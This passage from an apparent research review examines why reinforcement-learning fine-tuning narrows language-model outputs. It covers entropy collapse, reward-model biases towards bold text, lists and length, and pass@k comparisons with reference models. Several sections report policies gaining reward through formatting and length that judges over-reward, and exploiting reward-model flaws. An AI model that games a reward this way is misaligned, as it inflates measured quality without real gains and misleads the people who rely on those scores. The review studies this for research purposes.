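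In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an automatic check as the reward. They compared eight updates per batch with one, for which the limits never take effect. Entropy fell from about 0.25 to almost zero in both cases, mostly in the first 50 steps. Jin and colleagues found a clearer benefit from fewer updates, with a final entropy of 0.118 for one update per batch and 0.018 for four. The learning rates may explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues' main experiments used a rate almost three times as high for single-update training.

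Petrenko and colleagues reach the same conclusion from theory. Training on fresh samples avoids the extra narrowing that comes from reusing a batch, but entropy still falls if the model's confidence already matches the reward. They also prove that clipping limits how much entropy can change per batch. With the usual clipping limits, the entropy of a next-token distribution can't fall by more than 20% each time. This slows a collapse but doesn't prevent it, because 20 falls of 20% would leave about 1% of the original entropy.

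Some of the narrowing comes from rounding error. Petrenko and colleagues show that common training software stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format, and that the rounding makes the ratio of new to old probability slightly too large on average. Tokens with positive advantages then reach the upper clipping limit too early, and tokens with negative advantages reach the lower one too late. Both effects lower entropy. Two runs with the same algorithm and reward can therefore differ in diversity because their software rounds differently. Calculating the ratio in full precision removes the bias.

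### Does lost entropy pay for accuracy?

Cui and colleagues followed 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters through 2,400 updates on mathematics and programming, with automatic checks as the reward and no KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 updates. The relation between the two fitted a simple curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is the average token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Since exp(H) is roughly the number of tokens the model is effectively choosing between, the law means that accuracy rises in a straight line as that number falls. With invented values of a = 0.3 and b = 1, accuracy would be 45% at an entropy of 0.6 and 60% at 0.3. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a, here 70%.

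Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first 36 steps of training on the Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximate version of the law, but only for a learning rate that decays exponentially and a fully trained model that earns the maximum reward.

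Cui and colleagues describe the model as trading entropy for reward, but Jin and colleagues showed that the trade isn't necessary. When they added a bonus that held entropy near its starting level, accuracy rose as far as it did under the standard method. Across the versions in the table, final entropy varied by a factor of 60 while accuracy stayed between 42% and 45%. Cui and colleagues specify that the law describes runs in which nobody intervenes to control entropy, and they caution that it may not be universal because other groups have seen different patterns. In such runs, accuracy rises as entropy falls, but this doesn't establish that the gain in accuracy requires the loss of entropy.

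### A narrow target or a poor fit?

The feedback loop explains how a model becomes narrower, but not whether training is moving it towards the optimum of its objective or missing that optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum is narrow under common settings. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2026), Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues start from a varied target and argue that training drops parts of it.

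The target distribution is the reference model with wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. With a verifiable reward, the optimum of KL-penalised training approaches this target as β shrinks. Maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence, KL(policy ‖ optimum), which averages over the policy's own answers. It penalises the policy heavily for giving answers the target excludes, but only mildly for omitting answers the target includes.

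That penalty is so small that variety is easily lost. If the target splits its probability evenly between two kinds of correct answer and the policy gives only one, the reverse KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.0007, as much as a 0.07-percentage-point drop in accuracy would. When a policy can't be both accurate and varied, training will therefore reduce variety first. The forward divergence, KL(target ‖ policy), would be infinite in the same example.

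Kruszewski and colleagues tested the idea on formal proofs, with the Lean proof checker supplying the reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on about 10,000 problems, keeping the target fixed and varying the divergence in steps from forward to reverse. Versions near the reverse end were most often right on the first attempt, while versions near the forward end solved more problems when given many attempts. Because the target was the same for every version, a narrow target can't explain the difference.

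GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a flexible model could match the varied target under either direction of the KL divergence, so the reverse direction can't fully explain the narrowing. Something else must keep the model from reaching that target, and the feedback loop is a good candidate. Once the policy rarely gives an answer, its samples contain little evidence that the answer is missing. Wang and colleagues show that training with a KL penalty can converge to a policy that gives an option zero probability, even though the reference model allowed it. In their path-finding experiments, however, the penalty preserved many routes but reduced accuracy somewhat.

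When β is zero, as in Cui and colleagues' runs, neither account applies as stated. Every mixture of correct answers earns the same reward, so both varied and narrow policies can be optimal, and which one the model reaches depends on the course of training. A learned reward model rarely gives two answers the same score, so if β is small, the optimal policy is narrow and even perfect training would lose most of the variety.

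Researchers can separate the explanations by sampling directly from the target. With a verifiable reward and a small β, they can draw answers from the reference model and discard the wrong ones. If the trained model's correct answers are less varied than these, training has missed its target. With a learned reward, soft best-of-n with many candidates gives approximate samples from the target, provided β isn't too small. GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 allowed a similar comparison, and the results suggested that training had missed its target.

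Repeated training runs could help identify the cause. If sampling noise determines which answer wins, different runs should settle on different answers, and larger batches should slow the collapse. If every run settles on the same answer, the cause could be either a narrow target or a feedback loop that amplifies the model's initial favourite. Researchers could test between these by starting from a model that favours a different answer while keeping the original reference model in the KL penalty. A narrow target should lead the new run back to the old answer, whereas a loop would tend to amplify the new favourite.

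### How much carries over to a learned reward model?

The covariance formula applies to any reward, because it contains only probabilities and advantages. The effects of clipping and rounding depend on the algorithm, not the source of the scores. But the sign and size of the covariance could change with the reward. Cui and colleagues found it positive where likely answers tend to be correct. A reward model that favours unusual phrasing could make it negative for a while, and one that favours stock phrases would make it more strongly positive.

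The entropy–performance law is harder to transfer to training with a reward model. In that law, R is accuracy on problems with known answers, whereas a reward model's score can keep rising after real quality has stopped improving. A curve fitted to that score would therefore predict the score but not necessarily the quality.

A learned reward may also keep the loop running longer. When every answer in a GRPO group passes an automatic check, the advantages are all zero and the prompt has no effect on the weights. A reward model would still give the answers different scores, and the original GRPO divides the advantages by the spread of scores within the group. Two answers scoring 1.00 and 1.01 then get the same advantages as two scoring 0 and 1, so the model keeps learning from differences a human judge might not notice.

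Dierking and colleagues' RLHF runs partially test the mechanism, since the default answers became one-sided even without sampling noise. Kirk and colleagues compared finished models and did not track the covariance during PPO training. Recording entropy, covariance and the share of clipped tokens throughout a run with a learned reward would test the mechanism directly and require no extra generations.

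## Why do outputs come to share one style?

A reward model uses the same network to score answers to every prompt. If it tends to give bulleted answers higher scores, it does so for recipes, legal questions and condolence letters. Optimising against it can then give answers to unrelated prompts the same length, layout and stock phrases.

The usual measures of across-prompt diversity can miss a shift toward one style. Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so two answers on different subjects stay far apart even when both are bulleted lists. Kirk and colleagues found that best-of-16 kept its variety across prompts, but its outputs could still have shared a layout. Studies of style usually count stylistic features directly.

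### How a rare format becomes a habit

Suppose the reference model uses a bulleted list in 5% of its answers, and the reward model scores every answer with a list above every answer without one. Best-of-n then returns a list whenever at least one candidate contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.95^n. This probability is 19% for n = 4 and 56% for n = 16, and it reaches 99% at n = 90.

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning has no such limit. If lists score 0.5 points higher than other answers and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a list by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and 99.9% of its answers are lists.

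The ceiling of 56% also holds when the 5% is an average over prompts with different rates. In the extreme case, the reference model always writes lists for 5% of prompts and never for the rest. Best-of-16 then leaves the share at 5%, because none of the samples for the other prompts are lists. Training can spread the format much further. For a prompt on which only one reference answer in 10,000 is a list, the same factor of 22,000 raises the share to 69%. The model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes lists more likely for recipes may make them more likely for condolence letters.

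Real scores depend on content as well as format, which weakens both effects. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 and a list adds 1 point. Best-of-16 then returns a list 19% of the time. The training optimum with the same average score returns one 22% of the time, but the optimum at β = 0.1 again returns one 99.9% of the time. A uniform style therefore comes mainly from how far training raises the score.

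### Which features earn higher scores?

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers that contained a feature, removed only that feature, and checked which version each scorer preferred, using 200 pairs per feature. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the scorer preferred the version with the feature, so an unbiased scorer would get about 50.

| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
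|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias (FsfairX after debiasing) | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 |

All five reward models favoured bold type, but they differed sharply on emojis. Two developers using different reward models could therefore end up with styles that only partly overlap. Debiasing FsfairX against other flaws weakened its preference for bold type and strengthened its preference for lists.

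Some of these preferences come from the people who compare the answers. In about 50,000 human judgements from the Chatbot Arena website, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually favoured the same features as human raters, but more strongly.

Very little training data is enough to create a bias toward a particular format. Adding pairs that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the training data, raised the win rate for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold type raised its win rate from 57.5% to 88%.

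Those reward models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type as biases to correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for a subtler bias, in which a reward model gives higher scores to text that is more probable under one particular language model than under a panel of others. It reports evidence of this bias toward the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose outputs are common in public preference data. A developer who trains against such a reward model could import another company's style without training on that company's answers.

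### The same features under selection and training

Zhang and colleagues also optimised against a reward model they had deliberately biased towards bold type and lists. They used best-of-n on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's finished chat model, and trained a separate supervised version of Llama 3 that used much less formatting. The table gives the percentage of answers with each feature.

| | Bold | Lists |
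|---|---|---|
| Chat model, best-of-n with the fewest candidates | 42.8 | 57.1 |
| Chat model, best-of-n with the most candidates | 51.9 | 64.4 |
| Supervised model before training | 0.4 | 27.0 |
| After DPO on one fixed set of samples | 4.2 | 44.8 |
| After DPO in three rounds with fresh samples | 26.9 | 55.6 |
| After PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 |

Both methods increased the formatting, but the increases aren't directly comparable because the methods started from different models. The formula from the 5% example allows a rough comparison. The supervised model used bold type in 0.37% of answers. Starting from that rate, best-of-16 could reach at most 5.8%, and matching PPO would take at least 70 candidates. Lists were already common in that model, so three candidates could be enough to match PPO's rate for lists. Training therefore exceeded what a practical amount of selection could achieve only for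 bold type, which was rare to begin with.

The rate of bold answers under best-of-n also stayed well below its theoretical maximum. If every prompt had the same 42.8% rate and bold answers always won, choosing between two candidates would raise the rate to 67%. The actual rise was probably smaller because the chat model used bold type nearly always or never on some prompts, and because the reward model also responded to content.

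The training rows fit the feedback loop described in the previous section. DPO on samples from the original model barely increased bold type. DPO in rounds, although it used the same number of reward-model queries, sampled from a model that already used more bold type. PPO also raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with GPT-4 as the judge, from 10.2% to 28.8%. But GPT-4's judgments are biased toward bold type and lists, so formatting may account for part of the gain.

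The frequency of a feature in the preference data doesn't always predict the style that results. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on dialogues in which about 8% of the preferred answers and about 8% of the rejected ones contained lists. They trained five reward models with different pretraining seeds. After PPO with a KL penalty, roughly half of the outputs contained lists for three of the five, and also when they averaged the scores of all five.

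Averaging failed because the reward models shared this error, although they often disagreed about which answer was best. Two models with different pretraining seeds picked the same best-of-16 answer only 39% to 45% of the time. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging removes independent errors, but that the optimal policy still follows any bias the reward models share.

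Eisenstein and colleagues also ran best-of-n with up to 32 candidates on the dialogues, but tracked the use of lists only under PPO. If the supervised model used lists 8% of the time, like the answers it was trained to imitate, best-of-n would need at least nine candidates to use them half the time. The style also depended on what the reward measured. PPO doubled the length of summaries when the reward reflected human preferences, but shortened them and removed many of their numbers when it reflected factual consistency.

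Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied length in more detail, using LLaMA 7B and PPO on three tasks. They also drew eight answers per prompt from the supervised model and kept the longest. The average length of those answers is the most that best-of-8 could reach with any reward model, given the same candidates. Lengths are in tokens.

| Task | Supervised | PPO | Longest of 8 | Correlation of reward with length | Reward gain not due to length |
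|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 | 230 | 141 | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 | 257 | 249 | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 | 94 | 117 | 0.67 | 27% |

PPO's answers to general questions were far longer than best-of-8 could have made them. In conversations, however, best-of-8 would have produced longer replies than PPO if the reward model had scored only length. The technical answers were close to the 256-token output limit, so their row provides little evidence about either method.

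For the last column, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared scores within each band. The 2% for WebGPT is an unreliable estimate because few answers from the two models fell in the same bands. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 15%, so by this measure most of the gain still came from length.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting model beat the supervised one in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, nearly as often as ordinary PPO did (58%). Choosing the longest of eight samples won only 48% of comparisons, although those answers were longer. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length that improved the automated judges' ratings. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty steered the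 model away from repetition and towards fuller descriptions.

Changing the preference data could reverse the trend toward longer answers. When the Stack comparisons were balanced so that longer answers didn't win more often, PPO's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the supervised model's, and beat those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On the conversations, balancing hardly reduced the reward model's correlation with length, so how often longer answers win doesn't fully explain the bias.

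### Do raters reward familiar wording?

Phrasing is harder to count than bullet points. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a general cause for its sameness, which they call typicality bias. They argue that raters favour text that is familiar and easy to process, as psychologists have found for many other things people judge. Their model of the reward is

r = r_true + α log π_ref + ε,

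where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is its probability under the base model, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives

π* ∝ π_ref^γ × exp(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The bias raises the reference probabilities to a power γ greater than 1, much as a lower sampling temperature does. In the rainbow example, if all four colours are equally useful and α is twice β (so γ is 3), red rises from 40% to 64%, while blue falls from 30% to 27%, green from 20% to 8%, and violet from 10% to 1%. Neither a perfect optimiser nor a reward model that reproduced the raters' preferences exactly would prevent this loss of variety.

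*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates correctness and helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but the more probable one tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another. This is good evidence of a correlation, but part of α may measure quality, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer, so one can't calculate γ by inserting them directly.

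The same bias affects best-of-n differently, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. When all four colours are equally useful, any positive α ranks red first, and best-of-4 returns red 87% of the time. A very small α would barely change the training optimum. So best-of-n can produce less diverse outputs than training when answers are short and exactly tied on usefulness. When usefulness varies, a small α seldom changes which candidate wins.

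For long answers the comparison reverses. In the earlier example of 200-token answers, best-of-16 with a reward for predictability cut the average surprise from 100 nats to about 74. With γ = 3, the same bell curve would imply that the training optimum cuts it by 450 nats. Surprise can't fall below zero, so the bell curve no longer applies, and the optimal policy would write something close to the most predictable text available.

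Typicality bias, a preference for predictable writing, may help to explain stock phrases. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) uses "slop" for wording that models produce orders of magnitude more often than people do, such as recurring character names, sensory clichés, intensifiers and formulaic constructions. The paper cites typicality bias as a root cause of mode collapse, but nobody seems to have tested how much slop remains after training on preferences without that bias.

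AI judges now supply much of the preference data, and they may not share human raters' typicality bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, asked models from two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, to choose the better of two short stories. The OLMo-2 models slightly favoured the more predictable story at every stage of training, but the Zephyr models did not. Supervised training and DPO barely changed this in either family, although they made the models more sensitive to a story's length. The study used only ten writing prompts, so it could have missed a small change. It suggests that typicality bias may matter less where models do the judging, but it doesn't contradict the finding about human raters.

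### Sameness across deployed models

In the same study, Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how specific a style is to one family of models. They scored each story by how probable it was under a family's trained model relative to its base model. These scores rose after supervised training and again after DPO. The same stories tended to score high with the other family's trained model, with correlations of 0.68 for OLMo-2 stories and 0.80 for Zephyr stories.

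Subtracting the other family's result left 0.69 of OLMo-2's total shift of 1.02 nats per token, and 0.26 of Zephyr's 0.57. These models therefore each had both a general chatbot style and a style of their own. The stories became more predictable to an untrained model from the other family almost entirely during the supervised stage, before DPO used any preferences.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined sameness on a larger scale, using open-ended questions from real users. According to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), it found substantial sameness both among one model's repeated answers and among answers from different models. In *Forty Shades of Blue*'s own example of repetition within a model, Qwen3-8B gave only about 18 different answers when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue.

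The evidence for a hivemind is disputed. The best-known example is the claim that models' answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined those answers with several methods, including labeling what each metaphor compared time to. None of the methods supported the two-cluster claim.

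Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, and attribute much of the reported sameness to it. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe, whoever writes them. Some sameness remained after Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

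Even if everyone agreed that deployed models produce similar outputs, that wouldn't show that reinforcement learning caused the similarity. Companies rarely release the model from just before reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't measure what that training changed. Developers also train on overlapping web text and public preference data, and on outputs from one another's models, as the Olmo 3 developers did with answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models. Some products may use best-of-n selection internally, in which case their answers reflect both methods.

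## What does lost diversity do to exploration and repeated sampling?

Output diversity matters both during and after training. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm relies on sampled answers to find better ones to reinforce, which researchers call exploration. It can't reinforce a good answer that the model never samples. After training, a user may draw many answers to one hard problem and keep one that works, but extra draws don't help if they repeat the same wrong answer.

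### Breadth and depth

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, compares rejection-sampling fine-tuning with PPO, both run against learned reward models. Rejection sampling has breadth because the model writes K answers to each prompt from the same weights before training on the best ones. PPO uses only one answer per prompt, but it has depth because each answer comes from a model that earlier updates have already changed. Best-of-n has only breadth, since it never updates the model.

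Suppose a good solution combines two unusual steps, and the model takes each of them independently 1% of the time, so about one answer in 10,000 contains both. Best-of-64 has a 0.6% chance of drawing the solution. Sixty-four draws also have a 47% chance of including the first step, and if that step alone raises the score, training can make it common. Another 64 draws from the trained model then have a 47% chance of adding the second step. Alternating between sampling and training can therefore find the solution with a few hundred draws and the updates between them, while the frozen model would need thousands of draws.

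Continued training can also make an answer harder to find. If an answer combines several steps and the first scores slightly worse on its own, training makes that step rarer, and the combination soon disappears from the samples. The frozen model still produces the combination once in 10,000 answers. Training can move further from the original model's typical answers than selection can, but usually only when each stage scores better than the one before.

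Meta combined the two methods, using only rejection sampling until the fourth version of the chat model and then running PPO on top of the result. Each round of rejection sampling also drew from the newest model, which added depth and, as *Llama 2* notes, made the two methods more similar. The added depth had a drawback, because the third version, trained only on samples from the second, had more trouble writing rhyming poems than earlier versions did. Meta then added the best samples from all previous versions and says this solved the problem, but gives no figures.

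### What training needs from its samples

Policy-gradient training learns from differences in reward between sampled answers. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples answers in groups of eight, 92% of the groups contain no correct answer. If the reward depends only on correctness, all the advantages in those groups are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied the extreme case, in which none of the model's sampled answers are correct. They invented a programming language for puzzles, so that no model could have seen it in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a success rate of zero even with 128 attempts per puzzle. GRPO with a reward only for fully correct programs made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. Progress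 soon levelled off, but by then the model occasionally, though very rarely, wrote a fully correct program. When they switched back to the stricter reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

This is an example of depth. Partial credit gave the algorithm intermediate steps to reinforce, and the final model solved puzzles that best-of-128 from the original model could not. The same algorithm failed without partial credit, so the result depended heavily on the reward.

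A learned reward model seldom gives answers exactly equal scores, but the scores can be nearly equal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case using reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the current policy. It proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

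Reward variance is separate from accuracy, the share of answer pairs the reward model ranks correctly. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Training also depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose the four scores in the rainbow example moved ten times closer to their average of 1, with blue at 1.02, red at 1.00, green at 0.99 and violet at 0.96. Best-of-4 would still return blue 76% of the time, but every advantage, and therefore every plain policy-gradient step, would be a tenth as large. The original GRPO's rescaling of advantages would cancel a uniform shrinkage like this.

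Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using an existing reward model's scores as the true reward in place of human preferences. They compressed the gaps between these scores without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward with a variance of 0.11. They also trained five imperfect reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. True reward rose significantly more slowly with the compressed reward than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, even training on the uncompressed true reward raised it more slowly than training on an imperfect reward model.

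After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers. These correlations cover only six reward models, so their exact size means little. The advantage of an inaccurate reward model may be temporary, because true reward levels off sooner with such a model and can then fall.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, and losing diversity tends to lower it. In the rainbow example, raising blue from 30% to 80% cuts the variance of the scores from 0.030 to 0.011. A narrowed model therefore tends to learn more slowly from the same reward model. Slower learning does no harm if the model has settled on the best answer, but it makes a premature choice harder to undo.

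### Selecting from a model that has already been trained

*WebGPT* (2021) found that combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection offered little benefit over best-of-n alone. The combination should work better than either method alone if the two improve answers in different ways. The experiments used versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to answer questions by searching the web. Human judges preferred best-of-64 to single answers from the supervised model 68% of the time. They preferred the model trained by PPO, with the same learned reward model and a KL penalty, to the supervised model 58% of the time. If these two gains had added up in log-odds, the combination would have won about 75% of comparisons with the supervised model.

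*WebGPT* suggests two reasons. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n both optimise against the same reward model, whose flaws they can exploit. Reinforcement learning also "reduces the entropy of the policy, which hurts exploration". Exploration here means the range of candidates available to best-of-n, not the search for answers during training. This second reason is a hypothesis, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the first.

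Lost diversity could be enough to make a trained model worse than the supervised model when the best of many answers is selected. Suppose the supervised model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 64 answers then scores about 2.3 points above the average. If training raises the average by 1 point but halves the standard deviation, the best of 64 answers scores about 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 points above the old average, slightly less than without training.

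The result isn't universal, however. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, choosing the best of 16 images still helped after training, though less than before. It raised the share of correct images from 41% to 59% for the original model and from 68% to 78% for the trained one.

Temperature also affects how much best-of-n selection can raise reward. *Llama 2* reports that, after RLHF, the highest rewards among 10 to 100 samples came at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, so it recommends readjusting the temperature as training proceeds. A comparison that keeps the supervised model's temperature may understate how much best-of-n can still improve the RLHF model's reward.

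### When the original model overtakes the trained one

Problems with checkable answers allow a cleaner test. Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is also the success rate of best-of-k when the scorer always selects a correct answer if the samples include one.

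*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared reference models with versions trained on verifiable rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one sample per problem (k = 1), but the reference models overtook them as k grew to the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter reference model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

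The curves can cross because the two ends measure different things. Take two problems with invented success rates:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0.01% | 40% | 51% |

At k = 1, the large gain on the first problem outweighs the small loss on the second. At k = 256, both models solve the first problem almost every time, so only the loss on the second still affects the comparison.

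Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement-learning fine-tuning makes a model find solutions more efficiently without giving it new ones. On one competition, the reference model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard school problems. The reference model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. In contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat its own reference model at every number of samples k.

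They also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the reference model, which improved pass@k slightly but didn't close the gap. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Kirk and colleagues' stronger penalties also reduced diversity, so this is a second case in which a penalty meant to keep the policy close to its starting point failed to preserve it.

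The optimal KL-penalised policy would not have lower pass@k than its reference model, even at large k. When correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, this policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β) on every problem. No solvable problem becomes harder, so pass@k rises for every k, as it does under best-of-n with an accurate scorer. If pass@k falls on the training problems, then training has not reached the optimum. Most benchmark problems are new to the model, though, and a drop there could also occur because what the model learned on the training problems transfers badly to others.

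### Are the losses real, and does longer training remove them?

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, questioned the statistics behind these curves. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each k can't show that two curves cross. Yang tested nine public models under common limits on answer length, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically supported crossing, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

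Length limits also distort the comparison. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the reference model for DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, hit the limit in 31% of its answers, while DeepScaleR hit it in 12%. The curves did not cross at that limit. They appeared to cross at 16,000 tokens, though not reliably, and the crossing was statistically supported at 32,000.

Yang then sampled 128 answers per problem from each of several models on 1,060 competition problems, with the token limit set to 32,000. The table shows the trained model's lead over its reference model in percentage points.

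| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The two smaller models show statistically reliable losses, but neither 7-billion-parameter model does. The losses are also smaller than the largest gaps Yue and colleagues reported. Some earlier null results are weak evidence either way. For example, Yang estimates that a test of ProRL on 1,000 problems at the 16,000-token limit had only a 21% chance of detecting the likely loss.

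ProRL's developers gave the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. They argued that earlier training runs were too short, and showed that a model trained for much longer solved puzzles on which the reference model did poorly. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why longer training could help. Early in training, updates mostly raise the probability of options that the model already samples often. Once those probabilities are close to their maximum, a rare but better option can become more likely each time it is sampled. But in this theory, the expected update to an option is also proportional to its current probability, so an option that early training has nearly eliminated could take extremely long to recover.

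ProRL's result in the table shows that long training doesn't prevent losses in competition mathematics. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that extra training can even cause such losses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

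Chen and colleagues argue that if even one of the eight answers the model writes per problem is correct, 256 attempts will probably solve the problem almost every time. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but can still make the model's answers less diverse. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the reference model's on difficult benchmarks. Those updates could only make wrong answers less likely.

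They also followed problems that the reference model had failed in all 256 attempts. With ordinary training, the model solved some of these early on, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before, so the total didn't show the gains. However, failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.1% success rate would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

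On easier problems, training seems mainly to bring out solutions the model could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model, always choosing the most probable token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The reference model solved all 29 within 64 random samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both k = 1 and k = 256, but its method adds guidance from a teacher on the hardest problems, so some of the new solutions may have come from the teacher.

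Yang finds that training improved results on most hard problems on average, but the effect varied widely between problems. The reference model shared by DeepScaleR and ProRL solved two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. The loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model had settled on a single wrong answer, often the reference model's most common mistake. Drawing more samples on these problems mostly repeats the same mistake, and the model still failed on most of them when given as many as 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to start from.

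Yang also trained several models from the same starting point and sampled up to 4,096 answers to each of 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO versions fell behind the reference model at around 200 answers per problem and stayed behind, while a supervised version stayed ahead of it throughout.

### How many samples is one trained sample worth?

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* measures the same tradeoff for image generators trained with an automatic object detector as the reward. If the best image was always picked, it took about eight images from the original model, on average, to match one from the trained model, but the difference between prompts was large. When people looked through the images, about three were enough for prompts that didn't specify where objects should go. For prompts that did, people found a correct image among eight only 52% of the time, whereas a single image from the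 trained model was correct 92% of the time.

With 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the original model missed, and missed three that the original solved. With 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 10 of those 20, so training had made some rare successes more common. The other 10 could not practically be solved by sampling from the original model. Most of them combined unusual colours with a particular layout, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

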